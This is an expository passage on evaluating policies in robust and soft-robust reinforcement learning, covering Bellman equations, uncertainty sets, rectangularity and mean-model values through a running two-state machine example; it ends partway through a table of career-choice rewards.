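# Policy evaluation in soft-robust and robust reinforcement learning

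## Policy evaluation and uncertain transition probabilities

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and policy evaluation estimates how much reward a given policy will earn on average. That amount depends on the transition probabilities, which describe how likely each situation is to follow another when the agent takes a given action. In practice these probabilities come from limited data or a simulator and are rarely exactly right, so a policy that scores well under them may do badly under the true ones.

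Ordinary policy evaluation takes the transition probabilities as given. Robust reinforcement learning instead considers a set of possible transition probabilities and scores a policy by its expected return under the worst of them. Soft-robust reinforcement learning uses a less pessimistic score, such as the average expected return over the set.

### The Markov decision process

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decision making that goes back to operations research in the 1940s and 1950s. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition model p, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. Policies may also depend on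 the whole history, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that with a single given transition model, no such policy beats the best policy that depends only on the current state.

A run of the process yields a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability, at each step, that the whole process ends and pays nothing more.

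The return is random because the run is random, so policy evaluation computes its mean, the expected return. The value function V(s) is the expected return of a run that starts in state s and follows the policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return of a run that starts in s with action a and follows the policy afterward.

The example throughout is a machine with two states, running and stopped. While it runs, it earns a reward of 1 per step. After each step it keeps running with probability p; otherwise it stops for good and earns 0 from then on. The discount factor is 0.9. There is only one action, so there is only one policy to evaluate.

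### The Bellman equation

The value of a state is the reward that the agent earns there plus the discounted value of wherever it lands next. Written out, this is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The expression in square brackets is Q(s, a). For the machine, the stopped state has value 0, and the running state has value V = 1 + 0.9pV. Solving for V gives

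V = 1 / (1 − 0.9p).

In general there is one linear equation for each state, and a matrix formula solves them all together. Let L be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and let R be the vector of expected one-step rewards. Then V = R + γLV, and so

V = (I − γL)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals the infinite sum I + γL + γ²L² + …, and the power Lᵗ holds the probabilities of being in each state after t steps. The formula therefore adds up the discounted rewards that the agent can expect at every step.

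Inverting a matrix takes a lot of computation when there are many states. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against it and recommends applying the Bellman equation repeatedly instead. The method starts with any guess v for the values, and each update substitutes the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. If the initial guess is zero everywhere, the guess after n updates is exactly the expected discounted reward of the first n steps.

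The guesses converge because applying the right-hand side brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose guesses u and v differ by at most d in any state. When we apply the right-hand side to both and subtract, the immediate rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average of the differences u(s′) − v(s′), weighted by probabilities that sum to 1. An average of numbers no larger than d is no larger than d, so the new guesses differ by at most γd. An operation with this property is called a contraction. It leaves the true value function unchanged, so each round multiplies the current guess's maximum error by at most γ. The same argument shows that the solution is unique. If there were two solutions, the operation would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

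With p = 1, successive estimates of the machine's value are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. The error after n rounds is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, so it takes 44 rounds to fall below 0.1. With p = 0.5, the machine often stops, so the error is multiplied by 0.45 each round and falls below 0.1 after four rounds. The discount factor, 0.9, therefore gives the slowest rate at which the error can shrink, which occurs when p = 1.

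The equation's update for state s uses only the probabilities of transitions out of s. Uncertainty in the transition model can therefore be handled one state at a time, provided that the uncertainties for different states are independent of each other.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if p is exactly 0.5, the machine's return is still random. Half of all such machines stop after the first step and earn 1, a quarter earn 1.9, and an eighth earn 2.71. Studying p further will not remove this variation, though it averages out over a large fleet.

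Now suppose that all the machines share the same p and the owner of the fleet does not know it. Buying more machines no longer makes the average return predictable, because it settles near 1.82 if p is 0.5 and near 10 if p is 1, and the owner cannot say in advance which it will be. Observing the machines does help, since every step that a machine survives is evidence about p. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) makes the same point with a biased coin, where more flips narrow down the probability of heads but leave the next flip as random as before.

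Chance within a known model is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance of the model is called epistemic uncertainty. In work on Markov decision processes, they are also called internal and parametric uncertainty, respectively. In *Robust dynamic programming*, one of the field's founding papers, Iyengar (2002) reserves "uncertainty" for randomness with known probabilities and uses "ambiguity" when the probabilities themselves are unknown. Despite its name, the "uncertainty set" of robust reinforcement learning describes ambiguity in Iyengar's sense.

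In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) describe an experiment for each kind of variance. Internal variance is measured from the returns of many runs that start in the same state of a perfectly known model. Parametric variance is measured by repeatedly collecting a fresh dataset, estimating a model from it, and recording the value that model gives.

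Mannor and colleagues carried out their parametric experiment on the records of a mail-order firm with about 1.72 million customers and more than 160 million transactions. The firm decides which customers should get each new catalogue. With so many customers, the randomness in individual purchases averages out, so the firm has reason to care only about errors in the model. They built a model with 64 states, split the data into segments, and estimated the value of the firm's existing policy from each segment separately. The estimate from all the data was $5.88. The segment estimates had a standard deviation of 35 cents with about 0.66 million transactions per segment, and still 16 cents with about 16 million, roughly 25 times as much data.

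The effect of an error in p on the machine's value depends on the size of p. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the value goes from 1.82 to 2.17, but if p rises from 0.9 to 1, the value goes from 5.26 to 10. Because the value is a nonlinear function of the probabilities, it can be biased even when the estimates of p are correct on average. Mannor and colleagues derive a formula for this bias and find that it is typically much smaller than the standard deviation, so correcting for it is of little use.

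*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) argues that an ordinary Markov decision process represents random variation well but has no way to represent how far its probabilities should be trusted. A separate literature on risk-averse decision processes addresses the risk of bad random outcomes within a known model. Robust and soft-robust methods take the ordinary expectation over random outcomes and guard against a wrong model, although one soft-robust construction is equivalent to a form of risk aversion.

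### Uncertainty sets and model weights

Evaluating a policy without knowing the transition model requires first specifying what is known about it. The simplest specification is a single best guess, called the nominal model, which may be an estimate from data or the simulator in which the agent trains.

A single estimate of the transition probabilities can hide a lot of uncertainty about the value. Suppose the machine runs for eight steps without stopping. The observed frequency of survival is 1, which gives a value of 10. The Bayesian estimate that Mannor and colleagues use adds imaginary observations to the real ones. With one imaginary survival and one imaginary failure, it gives p = 9/10 and a value of 5.26, so the choice of statistical method nearly halves the value. The data also don't rule out much worse machines, since one with p = 0.5 would get through eight steps once in 256 attempts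 on average.

Robust methods therefore keep more than one model. The uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every transition model that the evaluator considers possible. Grand-Clément describes building this set from data by including every model whose probabilities lie within some margin of the observed transition frequencies, with the margin adjusted to the number of observations of each transition. Where the nominal model is a simulator, engineers can instead vary its physical settings. A policy from the simulator should still work if, for example, a factory replaces a robot arm with one that does not quite match the old specifications. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) uses sets chosen by hand in this way. For a task in which a cart balances a pole, the set consists of three different pole lengths.

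Model weights, written w, are a probability distribution over the models in an uncertainty set. They distinguish likely models from unlikely ones, which the set alone does not do. Mankowitz and colleagues give all models the same weight. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, derive the weights from data. They start from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of belief about the true model after seeing the data, and represent it by a finite sample of weighted models.

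Given weights, one can average the transition probabilities themselves. The result is the mean model:

p̄(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s′ | s, a).

The mean model is itself a transition model, so it has its own Bellman equation. But it need not belong to the uncertainty set, and it may describe a process that nobody believes is the true one.

From here on, the machine has two possible models, p = 0.5 and p = 1, with equal weight. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, when p = 0.5. When p = 1, the machine never stops and its value is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The mean model has a survival probability of p = 0.75, which neither possible model has.

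If a policy scores 1.82 under one possible model and 10 under the other, its overall score depends in part on how one combines the models. Robust evaluation takes the lowest value, 1.82, and ignores the weights. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018) argue in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* that this can make an agent too cautious. In their example, an agent who wants to make money can either found a startup, which may bring a fortune or bankruptcy, or teach in a school for a small, safe income. An agent that considers only the worst case will teach, however promising its projects are.

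Researchers have used the term "soft-robust" for three different approaches. Derman and colleagues evaluate the policy in the mean model. Lobo and colleagues take a weighted sum of the average return over all models and the average return over the worst fraction of them. In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) let an adversary pick any transition model but penalize it for departing from the nominal one.

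The score also depends on whether the true model stays the same for the whole run (fixed) or changes at random at each visit to a state (redrawn). Someone who buys one machine of unknown quality faces a fixed model. The model is redrawn if p instead depends on something that varies independently from step to step, such as the quality of each new batch of raw material. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for a broad class of ways to combine the models, the answers to these two questions together determine whether the score still obeys a Bellman equation over the states.

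## Robust evaluation by the worst transition model

The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return over the models in the uncertainty set 𝒫. For each starting state s,

V_R(s) = min over p in 𝒫 of V_p(s),

where V_p(s) is the ordinary value of s when the transition model is p. It helps to picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the transition model under which it earns least.

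The machine has only two models, so comparing their values gives the robust value, 1.82. But sets built from data usually contain infinitely many models, so robust dynamic programming replaces the search over whole models with a much smaller search at each state.

### The robust Bellman equation

For a fixed policy π, the robust Bellman equation is the ordinary one with a minimum in front:

V(s) = min over p in 𝒫 of Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

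Iyengar proved that this equation gives the robust value when the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the rest. Nilim and El Ghaoui wrote a similar recursion for an aircraft routing problem at about the same time. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to uncertainty sets where the uncertainties for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

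For the machine, the equation is V = min(1 + 0.45V, 1 + 0.9V). Since V is positive, the first expression is smaller, so V = 1/0.55, or about 1.82.

The robust Bellman operator applies the right-hand side to one guess to produce the next. Like the ordinary operator, it is a contraction. Suppose guesses u and v differ by at most d in any state. For any state s, let q be a model that attains the minimum for v. The update of u at s is a minimum over all models, so it is no larger than the result of using q with u. By the earlier argument for a single model, that result exceeds the result of using q with v, which is the update of v at s, by at most γd. The update of u therefore exceeds the update of v by at most γd, and swapping u and v gives the same bound in the other direction.

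As before, the equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. We still need to show that this solution, V, is the robust value. At each state, some model attains the minimum. We build a single model p* that uses, at each state, the transition probabilities of that state's minimizing model. Then V satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for p*, so V is the policy's value under p*.

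For any model p in the set, using p in the right-hand side gives at least V in every state, because V came from the minimum over the set. Repeating the update with p never lowers these values, and they converge to V_p. So no model in the set gives the policy less than V, and p* gives it exactly V. The argument holds as long as p* belongs to the set.

Grand-Clément describes the evaluation as a decision process in which the adversary is the agent, its action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the original one. Standard algorithms for finding good policies then find the worst model. One of them alternates between solving the ordinary Bellman equation for the current model and switching to the probabilities that are worst for the resulting values. Satia and Lave used this procedure in 1973 without showing that it converges. Grand-Clément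 gives an error bound that shrinks by a factor of γ per round. For the machine, the procedure starts at p = 1, which gives a value of 10. At that value p = 0.5 is worse, so the procedure switches to it, solves again to get 1.82, and stops.

### Finding the worst probabilities at one state

Each update requires a minimisation at every state. If the set at a state is a finite list of transition distributions, the update computes the expected next value under each one and keeps the smallest. Adding mixtures of these distributions does not change the minimum, because the expected next value is linear in the probabilities, so a mixture cannot give a lower value than every distribution in it. The machine's robust value is therefore 1.82 whether p is restricted to the two values 0.5 and 1 or can take any value from 0.5 to 1.

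Other sets contain all probabilities within some distance of an estimate. A convenient choice is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. With a limit of ε, the adversary can move at most ε/2 of probability between next states. The worst move takes this probability from the most valuable next states first and puts it all on the least valuable one.

Suppose the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, with estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The expected next value is 5. If ε = 0.6, the adversary can move 0.3 of the probability. It moves 0.2 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one to the worst, leaving probabilities 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the expected next value falls to 2.4. For the machine, an estimate of 0.75 with ε = 0.5 allows p to range from 0.5 to 1, which again gives 1.82.

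Most of the computation goes into sorting the next states by value, so for n states the running time grows roughly as n log n, compared with n for an ordinary expectation. Iyengar measured the extra running time for a related distance when computing optimal policies, which uses the same minimisation. With 500 states and 10 actions, the robust and ordinary methods both needed about 150 iterations, but the robust method took about 8.8 seconds and the ordinary one 4.7. With 2,000 states, the robust method took 650 seconds and the ordinary one 136. Iyengar calls these results preliminary and notes that the code was not optimised.

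Some sets, such as the contamination model, need no sorting. In this model, the true probabilities are a mixture of the nominal ones, with weight 1 − δ, and an arbitrary distribution, with weight δ. The adversary puts all of the arbitrary distribution on the state with the lowest value, so the minimum is (1 − δ) times the nominal expected value plus δ times that lowest value. A learning agent can also estimate such minima from samples of the nominal model.

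### Rectangular sets

The model p* combines the worst probabilities at each state, so the set of possible models must allow probabilities from different states to be combined freely. A set with this property is called rectangular, because any horizontal coordinate in a rectangle can be paired with any vertical one. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the probabilities independently for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses independently for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked.

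An example from Grand-Clément shows the difference. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, while action 2 leads to the bad state with probability p and otherwise to the good one. The good state gives a reward of 1, the other states give 0, and both the good and bad states lead back to the start. The unknown p is either 0 or 1. A policy that picks each action half the time reaches the good state half the time under either p, so with γ = 0.9 its robust value is 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or 2.37. If the two actions' probabilities were independent, the adversary could make both actions lead to the bad state, and the robust value would be 0. For a policy that never randomises, both kinds of set give the same robust value, because only one action's probabilities matter in each state.

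With an (s, a)-rectangular set, the minimum moves inside the sum over actions, so one can minimise for each action separately:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min over q in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ q(s′) V(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of allowed probabilities for state s and action a.

Now suppose that two states depend on the same unknown probability p, which is either 0.2 or 0.8. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability p, and otherwise the run ends with no reward. State 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p, and then the run ends. There is no discounting. A run from state 1 earns the reward with probability p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for either value of p, so the true robust value is 0.16.

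The robust Bellman equation gives a different answer. In state 2, the worse value of p is 0.8, so the state is worth 0.2. In state 1, the worse value is 0.2, so the state is worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. No model in the set uses p = 0.2 in state 1 and p = 0.8 in state 2. The solution is correct for a larger set, the rectangular hull of the original, which contains every combination of the states' probabilities.

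The proof of contraction above does not use rectangularity, so the Bellman operator exists and converges for non-rectangular sets too, but it may converge to the value for the hull rather than for the set itself. The statement in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that contractive Bellman operators do not exist for such sets is therefore slightly misleading. Grand-Clément proves a related result for the best achievable robust return. For closed sets, a Bellman equation with a minimum at each state gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular after mixtures of its models are added.

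There are exceptions if one restricts the rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies sets in which all transition probabilities are known mixtures of a few uncertain distributions, or factors, and shows how to evaluate a policy over them efficiently. The same factor can affect many states, so these sets need not be rectangular. But a factor that lowers the expected next value for one state lowers it for every state that uses it, so the adversary doesn't have to trade off one state against another, as it does in the two-state example, where a higher p helps in state 1 and hurts in state 2. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that, for these sets, evaluating the policy over the (s, a)-rectangular hull therefore gives the same answer.

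### Why evaluation without rectangularity is hard

For general sets of transition models, computing the robust value of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems with no known efficient method. Grand-Clément proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to the start.

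The proof turns the N points of the network into states and lets the adversary choose the probabilities of moving along its links. Each visit to the start gives a reward of 1, and the other states give none, so the adversary lowers the return by keeping the run away from the start for as long as possible. The probabilities of entering each state must add up to 1, as must those of leaving it, so the average time between visits to the start is at most N steps. Random variation in that time can only raise the discounted return, because an early visit adds more than an equally late one takes away. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γᴺ), and the adversary can reach this bound only if the run comes back to the start after exactly N steps every time, which is possible exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Computing the robust value would thus reveal whether such a cycle exists.

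*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) gives two methods for finding the worst transition model in a non-rectangular set. The first is a randomised search that finds the true worst model but is slow. The second follows the gradient of the return with respect to the model. It is efficient but only approximate, and its error bound grows with a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular.

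### Fixed and changing worst models

So far the adversary has picked one model and kept it for the whole run. A more powerful adversary could pick new probabilities at every visit to a state. Iyengar proves that, for an (s, a)-rectangular set and a policy that depends only on the current state, this extra freedom does not change the robust value.

This is because such a policy reacts the same way every time the run reaches a given state, so the changing adversary faces the same problem at each visit, and the same choice is worst each time. By always making that choice, it behaves like an adversary who picked a fixed model at the start. For the machine, p = 0.5 is the worst choice at every step, so alternating between 0.5 and 1 would only help the policy. Grand-Clément extends the result to s-rectangular sets, provided the changing adversary sees the current state but not the action before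 it chooses.

If the set is not rectangular, the two adversaries can reach different values. In the two-state example, an adversary who can change p between steps lowers the value to 0.04, while one who must keep p fixed lowers it only to 0.16. The rectangular hull therefore gives the right value if the true transition probabilities can change between steps, and too low a value if they cannot.

The result also fails for policies with memory. In Grand-Clément's example with the good and bad states, a policy can choose at random on the first visit, observe the next state, and from then on use the action that must lead to the good state. Against a fixed p, it earns 4.29, compared with 2.37 for always choosing at random. Against an adversary who can change p, it earns only 0.45, because its choices are predictable after the first visit and the adversary sends it to the bad state every time.

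### What the robust value guarantees

The robust value is the policy's minimum expected return over all models in the set, so it is a lower bound on the true expected return if the set contains the true model. Replacing the set with its rectangular hull keeps the bound valid, because adding models cannot raise the minimum.

The bound applies to the average over runs, so a single run can still do worse. It also does not cover models outside the set. If p is really 0.4, the machine's value is 1.56, and you could not tell from the calculation that 1.82 was too high.

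A set built from data contains the true model only with some probability. If the method used to build the set includes the true model 95 per cent of the time, the lower bound holds at least 95 per cent of the time. It may hold more often, because the policy can still do better under a true model outside the set than under the worst model inside it.

### Building the set from data

One way to build such a set is from confidence regions, an approach that Iyengar credits to Nilim and El Ghaoui. For each state and action, start with the observed transition frequencies p̂ and include every distribution q whose relative entropy from p̂ is small enough:

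D(q, p̂) = Σₛ′ q(s′) log( q(s′) / p̂(s′) ) ≤ c / (2n).

Here n is the number of observed transitions from that state and action. The constant c comes from the chi-squared distribution and depends on the number of states and the desired confidence. With two states and 95 per cent confidence, c is 3.84.

Suppose a fleet owner observes 100 machine steps, and the machines survive 75 of them. The estimate p = 0.75 gives a value of 3.08. The confidence region extends down to about 0.66, so the robust value is about 2.48. With 10,000 observations and the same survival rate, the region extends down only to about 0.74, and the robust value rises to 3.01.

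The chi-squared constant is a large-sample approximation and can fail badly for small samples. In the earlier example of a machine that survived all eight observed steps, p̂ is 1. Any q that gives positive probability to an unobserved event, such as stopping, then has infinite relative entropy, so the region contains only p = 1 and the robust value is 10. Iyengar also describes an L1 set that contains the relative-entropy set. For the eight steps, it includes values of p down to about 0.65 and gives a robust value of 2.43.

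When there are many states, each uncertainty set also needs a higher confidence level than the one wanted for the whole model. If 64 sets each contain the true transition probabilities with probability 0.95, independently of each other, the probability that they all do is only about 4 per cent. Raising this to 95 per cent requires making every set larger, which lowers the robust value.

A Bayesian set instead contains a chosen share of the posterior probability, which combines the data with a prior belief. For the eight steps, a prior with one imaginary survival and one imaginary failure gives a 95 per cent posterior probability that p is above 0.717, so the set from 0.717 to 1 yields a robust value of 2.82. Raising the share to 99 per cent extends the set down to 0.599 and lowers the value to 2.17. This method needs no special treatment for unseen events, but the stated probability is only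 as reliable as the prior. When the posterior is a sample of models, one can build the set around them in the same way.

### The charge of over-conservatism

The most common objection to robust evaluation is that it is too pessimistic, since even a very unlikely model can determine the robust value. If the machine has p = 0.5 with probability 0.001 and p = 1 otherwise, its average return is 9.99, but its robust value is still 1.82.

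Rectangularity can itself add pessimism, as the two-state example showed. Iyengar gives another example, based on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 however many of the 60 balls are blue. But a rectangular set treats the two announcements as if they came from separate urns. For the first, the adversary can choose an urn with no blue balls, so the ball is not green with probability only 1/3. For the second, it can choose an urn with 60 blue balls, so a ball that is not green is red with probability only 1/3. The bet's robust value therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

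Rectangular sets also use data inefficiently. Li and colleagues note that, with large samples, the smallest confidence sets for the transition model are ellipsoids that link the states. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the rectangular set, where every estimate is far off in the harmful direction at once. They add that policies chosen for the rectangular hull may perform poorly on new data.

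Defenders of robust evaluation can reply that a user who finds a 99 per cent set too pessimistic can choose a smaller 95 per cent set and accept a weaker guarantee. The loss of reward from being cautious can also be modest. Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated problems in which an agent must decide when to stop a process and collect a reward. With 95 per cent sets, the robust policies collected about 15 per cent less reward than the ordinary ones under the nominal model, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. However, there were only three simulated problems, and the worst case came from the same sets that the robust policies were designed for, which favours those policies.

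Whether a rectangular set is too pessimistic also depends on whether the transition probabilities can change between visits to a state. Iyengar compares road traffic with data networks. A vehicle takes so long to return to the same junction that conditions may well have changed, so it makes sense to choose the probabilities independently at each visit. Data networks run much faster, so an unusual delay may persist over many visits, and a fixed model is more realistic.

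Another approach is to limit how often the adversary can depart from the nominal model. The "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, allows at most k departures in a run. To evaluate a policy, one adds the number of remaining departures to the state. This number falls by one each time the adversary departs from the nominal model and otherwise stays the same.

Suppose the machine's nominal model has p = 1 and each departure lowers p to 0.5 for one step. With no departures, the value is 10. With one, the adversary uses it immediately, because discounting would reduce the loss from a later departure, and the value is 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.5. Two departures give 1 + 0.45 × 5.5 = 3.48, and three give 2.56. As the number of allowed departures k grows, the value approaches 1.82. A related approach allows unlimited departures but penalizes the adversary for each one.

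The k-rectangular sets extend this idea to other links between states, in problems with a fixed number of steps where no state occurs twice. Fixing the probabilities at some states may limit the adversary's choices at the others. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states, there are at most k different sets of remaining choices, whatever the adversary has fixed elsewhere. Ordinary s-rectangular sets have k = 1, because earlier choices never restrict later ones. In the two-state example, k is 3, because the choices for state 2 are {0.2, 0.8} before the adversary has fixed anything, {0.2} if it used 0.2 in state 1, and {0.8} if it used 0.8.

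Adding the set of remaining choices to the state restores a Bellman equation but enlarges the state space. State 2 is worth 0.8 if the adversary has already used p = 0.2, and 0.2 if it has used p = 0.8. In state 1, the adversary then chooses between 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2, which gives the correct robust value of 0.16.

This does not remove all the excess pessimism, because the adversary only has to be consistent within each run. Suppose each run moves to one of two states with equal probability. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is again 0.2 or 0.8. The expected return is 0.5 for either fixed p. But no run visits both states, so the adversary can use p = 0.2 in the first and p = 0.8 in the second, which lowers the value to 0.2.

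### Long-run average reward

Some systems, such as queues and warehouses, run indefinitely, and their owners care about the average reward per step. The robust version of this criterion is the lowest long-run average over the uncertainty set. Write g for this average. For an (s, a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − g + min over q in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ q(s′) V(s′) ].

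Here V(s) measures how much better or worse it is to start in s than elsewhere. Only differences between states matter, so adding the same constant to every V(s) gives another solution.

Suppose that mechanics restart a stopped machine with probability 0.5 per step, and that p is either 0.5 or 0.9. If we set the value of the stopped state to 0, the equation for that state gives V(running) = 2g. The worst p for the running state is 0.5, so its equation is 2g = 1 − g + 0.5 × 2g. This gives g = 0.5, which means that the machine runs half the time in the worst case.

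Without a discount factor, the earlier proof of contraction no longer works. If two guesses differ by the same constant in every state, their updates differ by that constant too, so the gap never shrinks. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure distance with a semi-norm that ignores constant differences. They construct it so that every update brings any two guesses closer by at least a fixed factor. Their result requires that, under the nominal model, the policy can eventually get from any state to any other and does not cycle through the states with a fixed period. If the uncertainty set is small enough, its other models share these properties.

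Using this contraction, Xu and colleagues gave the first bound on the number of samples needed to evaluate a policy under the robust average-reward criterion. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown only that the estimates eventually converge.

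## Soft-robust evaluation by the average transition model

A single unlikely model can determine the robust value. The simplest remedy is to replace the minimum over models in the robust Bellman equation with a weighted average. Derman and colleagues proposed this under the name soft-robustness, and Mankowitz and colleagues applied it to simulated robots. The result is the mean-model value V_M, the policy's expected return in the mean model p̄.

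### The mean-model equation

For an (s, a)-rectangular set, the robust value satisfies

V_R(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫 of Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V_R(s′) ].

With an average in place of the minimum, this becomes

V_M(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ′ pᵢ(s′ | s, a) V_M(s′) ].

All the models in the sum share the same next-state values V_M(s′), so one can average their probabilities first:

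V_M(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p̄(s′ | s, a) V_M(s′) ].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation of the mean model, and the earlier results for a single model carry over. Each update shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, the solution is unique, and a matrix formula gives it directly:

V_M = (I − γL̄)⁻¹R,

where L̄ = Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ is the weighted average of the models' state-to-state matrices under the policy.

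The machine's mean model has p = 0.75, so V = 1 + 0.675V and V_M = 1/(1 − 0.675) = 3.08. The robust value was 1.82. (The average of the two separate returns is 5.91, so averaging models and averaging returns can give very different answers.)

V_M also takes less computation than V_R. The soft-robust method averages the probabilities once, and every later update is an ordinary expectation, whereas the robust method must search for the worst probabilities at every state in every round.

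The mean-model equation is linear in the rewards, so the values of separate rewards add up to the value of their sum. The robust equation is not linear, and robust values do not add up in this way. Suppose one person earns 1 for every step the machine runs, and another earns 1 for every step it stands still. Together they always earn 1 per step, worth 10 in total. In the mean model their values are 3.08 and 6.92, which add up to 10. Their robust values are 1.82 and 0, because the worst model for one person is the best for the other.

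### Between the worst and the best model

If the uncertainty set is rectangular and contains all the models in the average, V_R is never greater than V_M. When the mean model is in the set, this follows directly because V_R is the minimum over the set. The inequality also holds when the mean model is outside the set, as p = 0.75 is when the only options are 0.5 and 1.

The proof for that case applies one update of the mean-model equation to V_R. For each state and action, the expected next value under p̄ is a weighted average of the expected next values under the separate models, so it is at least the minimum over the set. The update therefore gives at least V_R in every state. Because the transition probabilities are non-negative, each further update gives values at least as high as the last. The updates converge to V_M, so V_M is at least V_R. The same argument with a maximum in place of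 the minimum proves that V_M is at most the policy's value in the best model.

Rectangularity matters here because the proof relies on V_R satisfying the robust Bellman equation. Without rectangularity, V_R can exceed V_M. For example, suppose a run moves from a start state to state A with probability p and to state B otherwise. State A pays 1 with probability p, state B pays 1 with probability 1 − p, and then the run ends. There is no discounting, and p is either 0.2 or 0.8 throughout the run. The expected return is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 for both values of p, so the robust value is 0.68. With equal weights, the mean model has p = 0.5 everywhere and a value of 0.5. The soft-robust value is lower than the worst case because the mean model describes a process unlike either possible model. The robust Bellman equation would instead give 0.2, the robust value for the rectangular hull, which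 is below V_M as the proof requires.

Within the range from worst to best, the weights determine where V_M falls. As Derman and colleagues put it, putting more weight on pessimistic models gives a robust strategy, and putting it all on one target model gives an aggressive one. If the weight on the bad machine is w, the mean survival probability is 1 − 0.5w and

V_M = 1 / (0.1 + 0.45w).

| Weight on p = 0.5 | Mean survival probability | V_M |
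|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 6.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 4.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.82 |

Raising the weight on the bad machine from 0 to 0.1 lowers V_M by 3.1, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only 0.16. A small chance of a bad machine therefore lowers the value a lot in the mean model, though far less than under the robust criterion. With a weight of 0.001, V_M is still 9.96.

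### Where the weights come from

The equation takes the weights as given, and there is no standard way to choose them. Derman and colleagues treat them as prior information about the uncertainty set, but in their experiments they draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. For a cart that balances a pole, they sample five pole lengths from a normal distribution around the nominal length, then assign random weights to the five. The sampling already reflects which lengths are likely, so the random weights only add noise.

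Their version of the choice between a startup and teaching shows how much such a draw matters. There are three actions, all with the same unknown probability of success. The startup pays 100,000 on success and −100,000 on failure, teaching pays 2,000 or 0, and an intermediate career pays 5,000 or −100. The nominal success probability is 0.8, and the set contains 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Derman and colleagues report two draws of the weights. They put 0.47 and 0.63 of the weight on the worst model, which brings the mean probability of success down to 0.368 and 0.267. The expected rewards follow directly:

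| Model | Success probability | Startup | Intermediate | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.8 | 60,000 | 3,980 | 1,600 |
| Mean, equal weights | 0.48 | −4,000 | 2,348 | 960 |
| Mean, first draw | 0.368 | −26,400 | 1,777 | 736 |
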